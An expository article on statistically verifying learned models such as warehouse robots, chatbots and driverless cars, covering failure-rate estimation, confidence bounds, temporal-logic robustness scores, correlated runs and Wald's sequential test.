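# Statistical verification of learned models in changing environments: Bayesian and Monte Carlo methods

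## What is verified and how the claim is stated

Statistical verification estimates how often a system breaks a requirement. An engineer runs the system many times in randomly sampled conditions, counts the runs that break the requirement, and infers how often this will happen in use, with a stated degree of confidence. Researchers now apply the method to learned models, which are systems whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, such as a neural network that classifies images, steers a vehicle or writes text. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that such components need probabilistic claims because machine learning makes a system's behaviour look less deterministic from the outside.

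The two main families of technique are Monte Carlo and Bayesian methods. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging over random runs instead of calculating it exactly. Bayesian methods give the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and update it as results come in.

### The model and its surroundings

A policy is a learned model that chooses actions from what it observes. Each action changes the surroundings, which in turn affect the next observation. Because of this closed loop, a small steering error two seconds into a run can put a robot, eight seconds later, somewhere its training data never covered. Testing decisions in isolation would miss this, so the natural thing to test is a rollout, which is one complete run of the model in one sampled set of conditions.

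Suppose a warehouse robot has a learned controller that must take it across an aisle shared with forklifts and people, and the warehouse operator will accept collisions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings. (All figures about the robot are illustrative.) One rollout is one crossing, with its own starting position, sensor noise and traffic.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the set-up as s = f(x). Here x is the sequence of disturbances during the run, such as sensor noise or a forklift pulling out, and s is the resulting trajectory, or sequence of states. The function f includes both the model and its environment, because the robot's safety cannot be judged apart from the things it might collide with, such as the forklift.

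A classifier that labels single images has almost no feedback loop, but a language model in conversation has one because each reply affects what the user types next.

### Searching, estimating and proving

Engineers use the term "safety testing" for three different tasks. The first is falsification, which means searching for any x for which f(x) breaks the requirement. The second is estimating how often failures occur. The third is formal verification, which means trying to prove that no failure can occur. Corso and colleagues add a variant of falsification, which is to search for the most likely failure instead of any failure.

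Results from a search for failures are not an estimate of the failure rate, though people often treat them as one. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates the difference with a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A tester who reports 100 bugs found and fixed may therefore have barely changed what users experience. Similarly, the failure count from a benchmark of deliberately hard questions is useful for repairs, but it is evidence about everyday reliability only if someone can connect the choice of questions to actual use.

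Estimation is also weaker than proof. If a model fails in one run in a million, 100,000 rollouts will show no failure about nine times in ten. A proof would not miss such failures, but it requires describing the system and its surroundings mathematically and accounting for every possible execution. Corso and colleagues note that this works for small neural networks but generally not for those with millions or billions of parameters. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise names scale and the need for assumptions about the environment as the main obstacles. For most learned models of practical interest, estimation therefore provides the strongest quantitative claim available, and the wording of that claim matters a good deal.

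### The parts of a claim

The claim "the robot is 99.9% safe" is too incomplete to test. A complete claim has at least six parts, which the table lists for the robot and for a customer-support chatbot.

| Part | Warehouse robot (illustrative) | Support chatbot (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No collision | The dispute ends in the correct refund decision |
| Time horizon | 60 seconds from the order to cross | 20 turns of conversation |
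| Unit of exposure | One crossing | One billing dispute |
| Operational profile | Day and night traffic at one named site | One company's disputes, in the proportions in which they arrive |
| Bound on failure probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% |

The property is a precise requirement that each rollout either satisfies or violates. The operational profile is the probability distribution of conditions the model will meet in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes this notion from software engineering, citing work by Musa from 1993, and uses it to define the failure probability of a classifier. For a finite list of conditions the definition is a weighted sum:

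p = Σ fail(x) · P(x)

P(x) is the chance that the next rollout happens under conditions x, and fail(x) is 1 if the model fails under x and 0 otherwise. If the model behaves randomly, fail(x) is the chance that it fails under x. For continuous conditions, an integral replaces the sum.

The formula shows that p depends on both the model and how it is used. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the robot collides in 1 of 500 crossings when a forklift is present and in 1 of 5,000 when none is. At a site where forklifts are present for 5% of crossings, p is about 1 in 3,400, well within the requirement. At a site where they are present for 60%, the same robot with the same software collides in about 1 of 780 crossings and fails the requirement. Zhao makes a similar argument about language models. Two people can use the same highly ranked model and see very different failure rates because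 they ask for different things and count different things as failures.

Verification also requires a judge, which testers call the oracle, to decide whether each rollout failed. For a robot, the oracle may be a contact sensor. For a chatbot, it is often a person or a second language model, and either can be wrong. False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If a model fails in 1 of 1,000 runs and the oracle wrongly marks 1 in 500 good runs as failures, the measured rate is about 3 in 1,000, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. The claim should also state the model's version, since an update can make the old evidence irrelevant.

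### What the unit hides

Failures are counted per unit of exposure, which can be a mile, an hour, an episode such as a crossing, or a single decision. The choice of unit can make the same robot seem very safe or rather dangerous.

If crossings are independent, a robot that exactly meets the limit of 1 collision in 1,000 crossings has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 1,000 crossings without a collision. A robot that crosses 200 times a day reaches that number in five days, and a site with 20 such robots should expect four collisions a day. An operator who wants a 99% chance of 1,000 crossings without a collision needs a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per crossing, which is a hundred times stricter.

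A collision rate sounds far better when it is stated per decision instead of per crossing. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 600 decisions in a 60-second crossing, so one collision in 1,000 crossings becomes one in 600,000 decisions for the same robot. Counting decisions also makes it easy to mistake 1,000 crossings for 600,000 independent pieces of evidence, when the 600 decisions within each crossing depend heavily on each other.

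An image classifier can be assessed per image, but some systems have no obvious unit. For cars, assessors use trips, miles or hours, and Zhao warns that these measures are not interchangeable, since a rate per hour rests on different statistical assumptions from a probability per trip. For a chatbot, single replies are easy to count, but a customer with a billing dispute cares whether it gets resolved, which may take several turns. If the unit is the dispute, whoever writes the claim has to specify how to count one that the customer abandons halfway.

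### Turning a trajectory into pass or fail

A requirement such as "no collision" must be stated exactly before a computer can check it against thousands of logged trajectories. Most engineers in this field use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Signal temporal logic is the variant for real-valued measurements such as distances and speeds. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, and are combined with "and", "or" and "not" and the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

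Corso and colleagues give two examples. Within 100 seconds, a vehicle must *eventually* be less than 10 feet from its goal. Two aircraft must *always* avoid being both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

For the warehouse robot, let d(t) be the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest object at time t. A measured gap cannot fall below zero, so the engineer plays safe and counts any approach to within 5 centimetres as a collision. The property is then

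always, for t from 0 to 60 seconds: d(t) > 0.05

and the full requirement is that a crossing drawn from the site's operational profile violates this property with probability below 0.001, a bound that the tests must support with 95% confidence.

A robot that never enters the aisle satisfies the property, so the operator needs a second property with its own bound, that the robot *eventually* reaches the far side within 60 seconds. Rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow" can also be satisfied trivially, because they hold if A never happens. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a software tool for checking such formulas, considers the rule that every request must receive a grant within five time units. A log with no requests passes. In the warehouse, "whenever a person steps out, the robot stops within one second" holds in every crossing where nobody steps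 out. If people step out in 2% of crossings, 1,000 rollouts without a violation test the rule only about 20 times.

Pass or fail also throws information away, since a crossing that clears a shelf by a metre and one that clears it by a hair both count as passes. A robustness score keeps the margin. It is a single signed number for the whole trajectory, positive for a pass and negative for a fail. (The word "robustness" has another common use in machine learning, for a model's resistance to small changes in its input.) The rules for computing it are short:

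- For a comparison such as d > 0.05, the score at each moment is the difference, d − 0.05.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Yamaguchi and colleagues show two runs of a standard feedback controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. The output peaks 0.048 below the limit in one run, which scores +0.048, and 0.198 above it in the other, which scores −0.198. A robot crossing whose narrowest gap was 35 centimetres scores +0.30, and one whose narrowest gap was 2 centimetres scores −0.03.

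*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows that if a signal has a positive score ε, any other signal that stays within ε of it at every moment also passes. The score may underestimate the distance to the nearest failing signal. The paper plots two signals that satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it easily and the other only just, and a little added noise makes the second one fail.

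They also account for the time between log entries, which the property covers but the log does not. If the robot logs the gap ten times a second and the gap can change by up to 2 metres per second, it may fall as much as 10 centimetres below the lowest logged value. A crossing with a logged score of +0.04 might therefore have been a collision by the engineer's definition, but one with a logged score above +0.10 cannot have been.

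The score has other weaknesses. When a formula mixes quantities, the one with the largest numbers tends to dominate, so a speed in millimetres per second would outweigh a gap in metres unless someone rescales them. The usual score also measures displacement only in space, so it doesn't directly measure how late the robot could brake and still pass. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, propose a version that covers shifts in space and time jointly. The score can't replace the failure probability, because a fleet can have a large average margin and still collide too often. The score is most useful for steering a search towards near misses.

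### Why sample instead of calculate

Once a formula sorts every trajectory into pass or fail, the next step is to find the total probability of the failing ones. The older method is to list every state the system can be in, with the probability of each transition, and solve the resulting equations numerically. This is very accurate where it works, but the number of states multiplies with every variable, a problem called the state space explosion. Ten variables with 100 possible values each already give 10²⁰ states.

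In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* to simulate the system and apply a statistical test to the results. Their procedure needs only the ability to generate sample runs. They put a time limit on each property so that every simulation ends. Their motive, which they repeated in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, was that numerical methods scale poorly and work only for restricted classes of system. The approach became known as statistical model checking, which tests a temporal property of a system by statistical inference from sampled runs. Larsen and Legay, in *30 years of Statistical Model Checking*, trace the underlying idea to a 1991 paper by Larsen and Skou.

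Younes and Simmons's method suits neural networks, although they did not have them in mind, because the statistics are the same whether the runs come from a queue of jobs or a network with a billion parameters. The method can give a wrong answer, so the claim has to include the probability of error.

### Two probabilities, and what confidence means

Younes and Simmons describe their verification as "probabilistic in two senses", and the distinction applies to every claim of this kind. In the warehouse claim, the 1 in 1,000 figure describes the robot, while the 95% describes the testing. More testing can raise the confidence without changing how dangerous the robot is.

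A bound on the failure probability is close to meaningless without its confidence level, because the two can trade off against each other. After 3,000 independent crossings without a collision, an engineer may claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, or below about 1 in 650 with 99% confidence.

The meaning of the 95% depends on the method. A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. If many engineers each ran their own 3,000 crossings and applied the same 95% procedure, at least 95% of their ranges would contain the robot's true collision rate. The method gives no probability for any one engineer's range, which either contains the true rate or doesn't. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which is a probability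 distribution for the value before seeing the data. Most people think this is what a confidence interval is. Using a credible interval requires someone to choose and defend the prior.

Bayesian and frequentist claims often nearly agree. With a uniform prior over failure rates from 0 to 1, the 95% credible bound after 3,000 failure-free crossings matches the confidence bound to three significant figures. But the two kinds of claim can also differ greatly. If 900 of 1,000 candidate controllers are too dangerous, a test that wrongly passes 5% of dangerous controllers and rightly passes 95% of good ones will pass 45 dangerous controllers and 95 good ones. Of the controllers that pass, 32% are dangerous, even though the test's error rate is 5%.

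Younes and Simmons first define their error limits correctly, as limits on the probability of reaching the wrong verdict when a given hypothesis is true. A page later they state the guarantee as the probability that the hypothesis is true given the verdict, which does not follow from the first definition without a prior.

### What is random, what is unknown and what someone chooses

All of these probabilities depend on what is treated as random. Several things vary from one crossing to the next in ways an engineer can reasonably sample: the robot's starting position, the noise in its sensors, the movements of forklifts and people, and any random choices the policy makes. A language model adds many such choices, since it normally picks each word by a weighted random draw. Even a frozen program with no internal randomness has a failure probability, because its inputs vary.

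Other things are fixed but unknown. Suppose the robot collides in 1 of 5,000 crossings on a new floor and 1 of 625 on a worn one, and nobody knows which kind the customer has. An engineer who simulates both floors equally often gets an average of 0.9 in 1,000, just within the limit. But no real warehouse has the average floor. A site with a worn floor will see 1.6 collisions per 1,000 crossings, day after day. The honest options are to find out about the floor, to report a separate figure for each kind, or to put a prior on it and say so. (The floor figures are illustrative.)

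A verification result can also depend on conditions that someone chooses. Larsen and Legay point out that simulation is well defined only for purely probabilistic systems. If a model of the warehouse allows a forklift driver to turn left or right but gives no probabilities, the engineer must supply them before the turn can be sampled, and the result then depends on the probabilities chosen.

The difficulty is worse when there is an adversary. *Science of Safe AI* treats safety against adversaries as a separate category from safety with respect to a system's states. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to one in a million ordinary prompts, but an attacker who finds a prompt that triggers one can send it repeatedly. Engineers can still estimate how often a particular attack succeeds by fixing the attack and sampling everything else, but the estimate holds only for that attack, and the next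 attacker may well try a different one.

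## Estimating a failure rate from repeated runs

Once an engineer has fixed the property, the operational profile and the way of judging each run, they can estimate the failure probability as the share of rollouts that fail. Working out how far this estimate might be from the true probability takes more care. For rare failures, that depends much more on the number of failures observed than on the number of runs.

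### The estimate and its variance

Let X be 1 if a rollout violates the property and 0 if it satisfies it. If the engineer draws n rollouts independently from the operational profile, each X has mean p, the failure probability. The natural estimate of p is the sample mean, where k is the number of failures:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n = k / n

This is the simplest Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, so if many engineers repeated the whole test, their estimates would average out to p.

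Because X is always 0 or 1, X² equals X, and the variance of a single run is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n². So

Var(p̂) = n · p(1 − p) / n² = p(1 − p) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and it measures the typical distance between the estimate and the true failure rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

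For a rare failure, the error matters mainly relative to p. Dividing the standard error by p gives roughly 1/√(np) when p is small, where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected failures, however rare they are. If the warehouse robot collides in 1 of 1,000 crossings (again an illustrative figure), the engineer needs about 100,000 crossings, and if it collides in one of a million, about 100 million. At the 1-in-1,000 rate, the standard error after 1,000 crossings is about as large as the collision rate.

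### Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson

A standard error describes typical behaviour and guarantees nothing. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any n independent results that lie between 0 and 1:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.05, estimating the robot's collision rate to within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million crossings. Even then, the result is rather weak, since an estimate within 0.001 of a true rate of 0.001 could be anything from 0 to 0.002.

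The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the variance of a single run is highest, at 0.25. At p = 0.001 the variance is about 250 times smaller, but the bound does not use this fact. The bound is more useful when p is not even roughly known and a coarse estimate is enough, since 738 runs suffice to estimate p within 0.05. It also works for results that are fractions, such as the share of a customer's questions that a chatbot answers correctly.

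For pass-or-fail results, the Clopper-Pearson interval is usually much tighter. It uses the exact probability of seeing j failures in n independent runs:

P(j failures) = C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. After observing k failures, the engineer finds the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. That value is the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would make k or fewer failures even less likely. For a two-sided 95% interval, the engineer allows 2.5% at each end and finds the lower limit from the chance of k or more failures.

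If there are no failures at all, the probability reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the number of runs needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, n is 2,995. It can be approximated as 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Hoeffding's one-sided bound requires about 1.5 million collision-free crossings for the same claim, or 500 times as many.

A test that allows one collision needs about 4,740 crossings, and one that allows two needs about 6,290. The engineer must choose a plan before testing starts, since extending a test after a bad result changes its error rate.

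The zero-failure test is the shortest, but many robots that meet the safety requirement fail it. A robot that collides in 1 of 2,000 crossings is twice as safe as the operator requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 crossings without a collision. Even a robot ten times as safe as required would fail about a quarter of the time. An engineer who expects the robot to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows some collisions.

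### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Most published error bars use neither method. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The resulting 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If the robot completes 100 crossings without a collision, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, so the engineer would have to report a collision rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same data is about 3%.

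Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, document the problem for tests of language models, some of which have very few questions. On one set of 20 questions about using software tools, the normal method produced some intervals of zero width and others that extended beyond 100%. To measure how often such intervals miss the true rate, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate how much their average varies, also fell short of 95%. It can't help after a test without failures, because no resample contains a failure either.

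The 92.5% coverage is an average over rates that were mostly far from zero. Coverage is much worse for a robot whose true collision rate is 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 crossings has a 37% chance of no collisions, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate. Under the binomial distribution, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The title of the full paper warns against the normal method below "a few hundred datapoints", but even 1,000 runs can be far too few when failures are rare, because the test needs to produce a reasonable number of failures.

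Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation than the normal one, or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. This seems right for comparing the accuracy of language models, since Clopper-Pearson intervals usually cover the true value more often than they need to. For a safety limit, however, the extra width is useful because it ensures that the error rate never exceeds the stated one. By the one-sided Wilson method, about 2,700 collision-free crossings would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a robot whose true collision rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 6.7% chance of passing that test, which is more than the stated 5%.

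### What driverless miles can show

The zero-failure formula became well known in the debate over self-driving cars. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as a run and used the 2013 US death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

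That is the minimum. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. That calculation allows a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the cars are safer and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the minimum for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. However, a developer with other relevant evidence can use Bayesian methods to combine it with the test miles.

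Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by itself when they wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It did this by running a public taxi service, which is rather different from proving safety before release. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
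|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The first row corresponds to about 180 crashes, so the relative standard error of Waymo's rate is about 7%. The human rate is less certain because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to account for these crashes, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction.

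The second row is based on only about three crashes. An exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be nearly three times the observed one. Even then, it would be less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the report, so the count may be slightly too low.

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about injuries from an earlier part of the same record. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept only those crashes in the federal reports that a person would probably have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers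 and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 driverless crashes. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for them.

Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles for deaths, but RAND's figure assumes that no deaths occur, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes them, so some of those three crashes may have been fatal. If none was, the 95% upper limit would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the human death rate that RAND used. If one was, the limit would be about 1.75.

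The RAND benchmark is also a poor match for these cars. It counts deaths in all kinds of vehicles on all US roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets in a few areas and excludes freeways. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes on the roads it uses, but says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The injury record is good reason to expect fewer deaths too, since the same kinds of crash cause both, but it does not measure the death rate. The figures also pool many versions of Waymo's software, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe its latest release.

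### Runs that fail together

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but in practice they may not be. An engineer may replay one recorded traffic scene ten times with different sensor noise, and if the robot misjudges a forklift in that scene once, it will probably do so again. Similarly, a tester who gives a chatbot the same prompt 50 times learns how often it fails on that prompt, but not much about how often it fails on other customers' prompts.

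Suppose a test consists of clusters of m runs each, and that any two runs in the same cluster have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Each run then varies along with the m − 1 others in its cluster, and the variance of the estimate becomes

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p) / n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the second bracket the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

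Suppose the warehouse engineer runs 3,000 simulated crossings by replaying 300 recorded scenes ten times each, and ρ is 0.5 (illustrative figures). The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the crossings are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If none ends in a collision, the engineer can claim a collision rate below about 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent crossings would support. This limit is approximate because the effective sample size corrects the variance, not the whole distribution. The engineer also can't estimate ρ from a test in which every outcome is the same. A safer choice is to count one crossing per scene, which leaves 300 independent crossings and a limit of about 1 in 100.

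How much this matters varies widely between real tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

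The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so by the formula above, 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, so 40 tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Using so few projects also biased the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it gave some projects more weight than they have in the full set, and a larger sample of the same kind would not remove that bias.

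The usual correction after the runs are finished is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommended for language-model tests in 2024. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus, for every pair of runs in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the average, divided by n². When runs in a cluster tend to fail together, these products are mostly positive and the interval widens.

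The correction needs a fair number of clusters to work. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were still too narrow for small tests, while a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly gave about the right coverage. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole clusters. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ.

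Qiu found it better to estimate the correlation beforehand, either from a small pilot study or from other models' results on the same test, and to widen the ordinary interval accordingly. This restored coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98% on the tests that drew on few sources. It worked less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. When a safety test has a limited number of runs, it is therefore better to use them on new scenes or prompts before using them on repeats.

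### Neural controllers in simulation

Simulated rollouts often take so little compute that engineers can run thousands of them. Deep statistical model checking, which dates from 2020, was an early application of this approach to neural networks. It starts with a formal model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every outcome. The model doesn't specify which action to take, so the neural network chooses one each time the simulation reaches a new state. This produces a random process that engineers can sample without looking inside the network.

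The method's developers tested it on Racetrack, a simple driving game in which a car on a grid must reach the finish without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine changes in velocity, and on a slippery road that change has a 20% chance of not taking effect. The developers estimated the crash probability from every starting square to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, and drew the results as a heat map. The probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track, but above 0.5 on large parts of two others.

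The maps also showed problems that the training scores did not, and that a single failure rate for each track would not have shown. On the large track, extending the training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average reward, but the chance of reaching the finish from one area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started from the same line in training found a route along the bottom and never learned to drive along the top.

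Later work scaled the large track up to nearly 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting square hardly grew, as expected from the formulas above, which don't include the number of states. The time per square rose roughly in line with the size of the map because each run took longer. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their p(1 − p) was close to its maximum, whereas bad networks nearly always crashed and good ones nearly always finished. Members of the group that developed the method have since used such results to improve training, and have built a toolbox that combines training with this kind of checking. Racetrack is still much simpler than real driving, because there is no other traffic and the car's exact position and speed are always known.

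In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested neural controllers for three systems with continuous motion: a car that has to climb out of a valley, a two-legged walking robot and a magnet held in the air by an electric current. Each requirement was a signal temporal logic formula that the system had to satisfy with at least a given probability. The walking robot's network had layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the proof tools of the time.

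Zarei and colleagues simulated runs in batches. After each batch, they used the Clopper-Pearson formula to calculate the chance of a wrong verdict, and they stopped when it was low enough. They repeated this procedure 100 times for each setting. The average number of runs needed for a verdict ranged from fewer than four to about 330, and it was high when the true probability was close to the required one. The strictest setting required success in 98% of runs, which is much less strict than the warehouse robot's requirement.

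The repetitions agreed at least 98% of the time when the permitted error was 1%, but agreement fell to 92% in one setting when the permitted error was 5%. These figures measure consistency more than correctness, because Zarei and colleagues did not know the true answer and compared each verdict with the majority of the 100. Some of the stated conclusions are also clearly wrong. The paper reports that the magnet's tracking error stays below 1.05 with probability 0.5 but does not stay below 1.1 with the same probability, which is impossible because any error below 1.05 is also below 1.1. The paper therefore provides better evidence that the method is practical for large networks than it does about these particular controllers.

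The 92% could be due to chance, since 100 repetitions are not many, or it could come from the procedure. A Clopper-Pearson bound holds when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but this procedure recalculated the bound after every batch and stopped as soon as the result looked good enough.

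## Deciding when to stop testing and which of two models is better

An engineer who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will pass dangerous models more often than the stated error rate allows. Both the batch-by-batch procedure of Zarei and colleagues and the common habit of extending a failed test carry this risk.

### What repeated checks do to the error rate

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the warehouse robot collides in exactly 1 of 1,000 crossings, so it does not meet the requirement. The engineer begins with the plan that requires 2,995 crossings without a collision. After a collision, the engineer switches to the plan that allows one collision in about 4,740 crossings, and after another, to the plan that allows two in about 6,290. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing this robot, but the chance that the robot passes at least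 one is 7.6% with the first two plans and 9.4% with all three. If the engineer could keep extending the test this way without limit, the robot would be certain to pass eventually.

Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades ago, because doctors want to end a trial early if one treatment is clearly better. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that made the problem clear to doctors. McPherson showed that testing the accumulating data ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. A textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, reports almost the same figure, 19%, from 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), which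 concerns experiments on websites, cites simulations in which checking after every result raised the false-positive rate above 50%.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that takes the repeated checks into account. The engineer first chooses two collision rates, an acceptable one, p₀, and a dangerous one, p₁. After n crossings with k collisions, the likelihood ratio is the probability of these results at the dangerous rate divided by their probability at the acceptable rate:

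Λ = [p₁ᵏ · (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p₀ᵏ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

In the sequential probability ratio test, the engineer rejects the robot if Λ reaches an upper threshold A, accepts it if Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise runs another crossing.

The thresholds follow from the permitted error rates. Let α be the chance of rejecting an acceptable robot and β the chance of accepting a dangerous one. Any sequence of crossings that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable rate. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives

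1 − β ≥ A · α

The same argument for sequences that end in acceptance gives β ≤ B · (1 − α). Wald therefore set A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). If both error rates are 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19.

Suppose the engineer chooses 0.0005 as the acceptable rate and 0.002 as the dangerous one. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of Λ, because each crossing then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

- A crossing without a collision changes it by ln(0.998/0.9995), or about −0.0015019.
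- A collision changes it by ln(0.002/0.0005), or about +1.386.
- The engineer accepts the robot at −ln 19, or about −2.944, and rejects it at +2.944.

The test accepts the robot after 1,961 crossings without a collision (2.944/0.0015019, rounded up). Each collision adds about 923 crossings (1.386/0.0015019) to the number needed for acceptance. Rejection takes at least three collisions, and three are enough only if the third comes within the first 811 crossings.

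The test takes about 3,400 crossings on average if the true collision rate is 0.0005 and about 2,450 if it is 0.002. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 5,900 crossings and allows six collisions. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of these collision rates.

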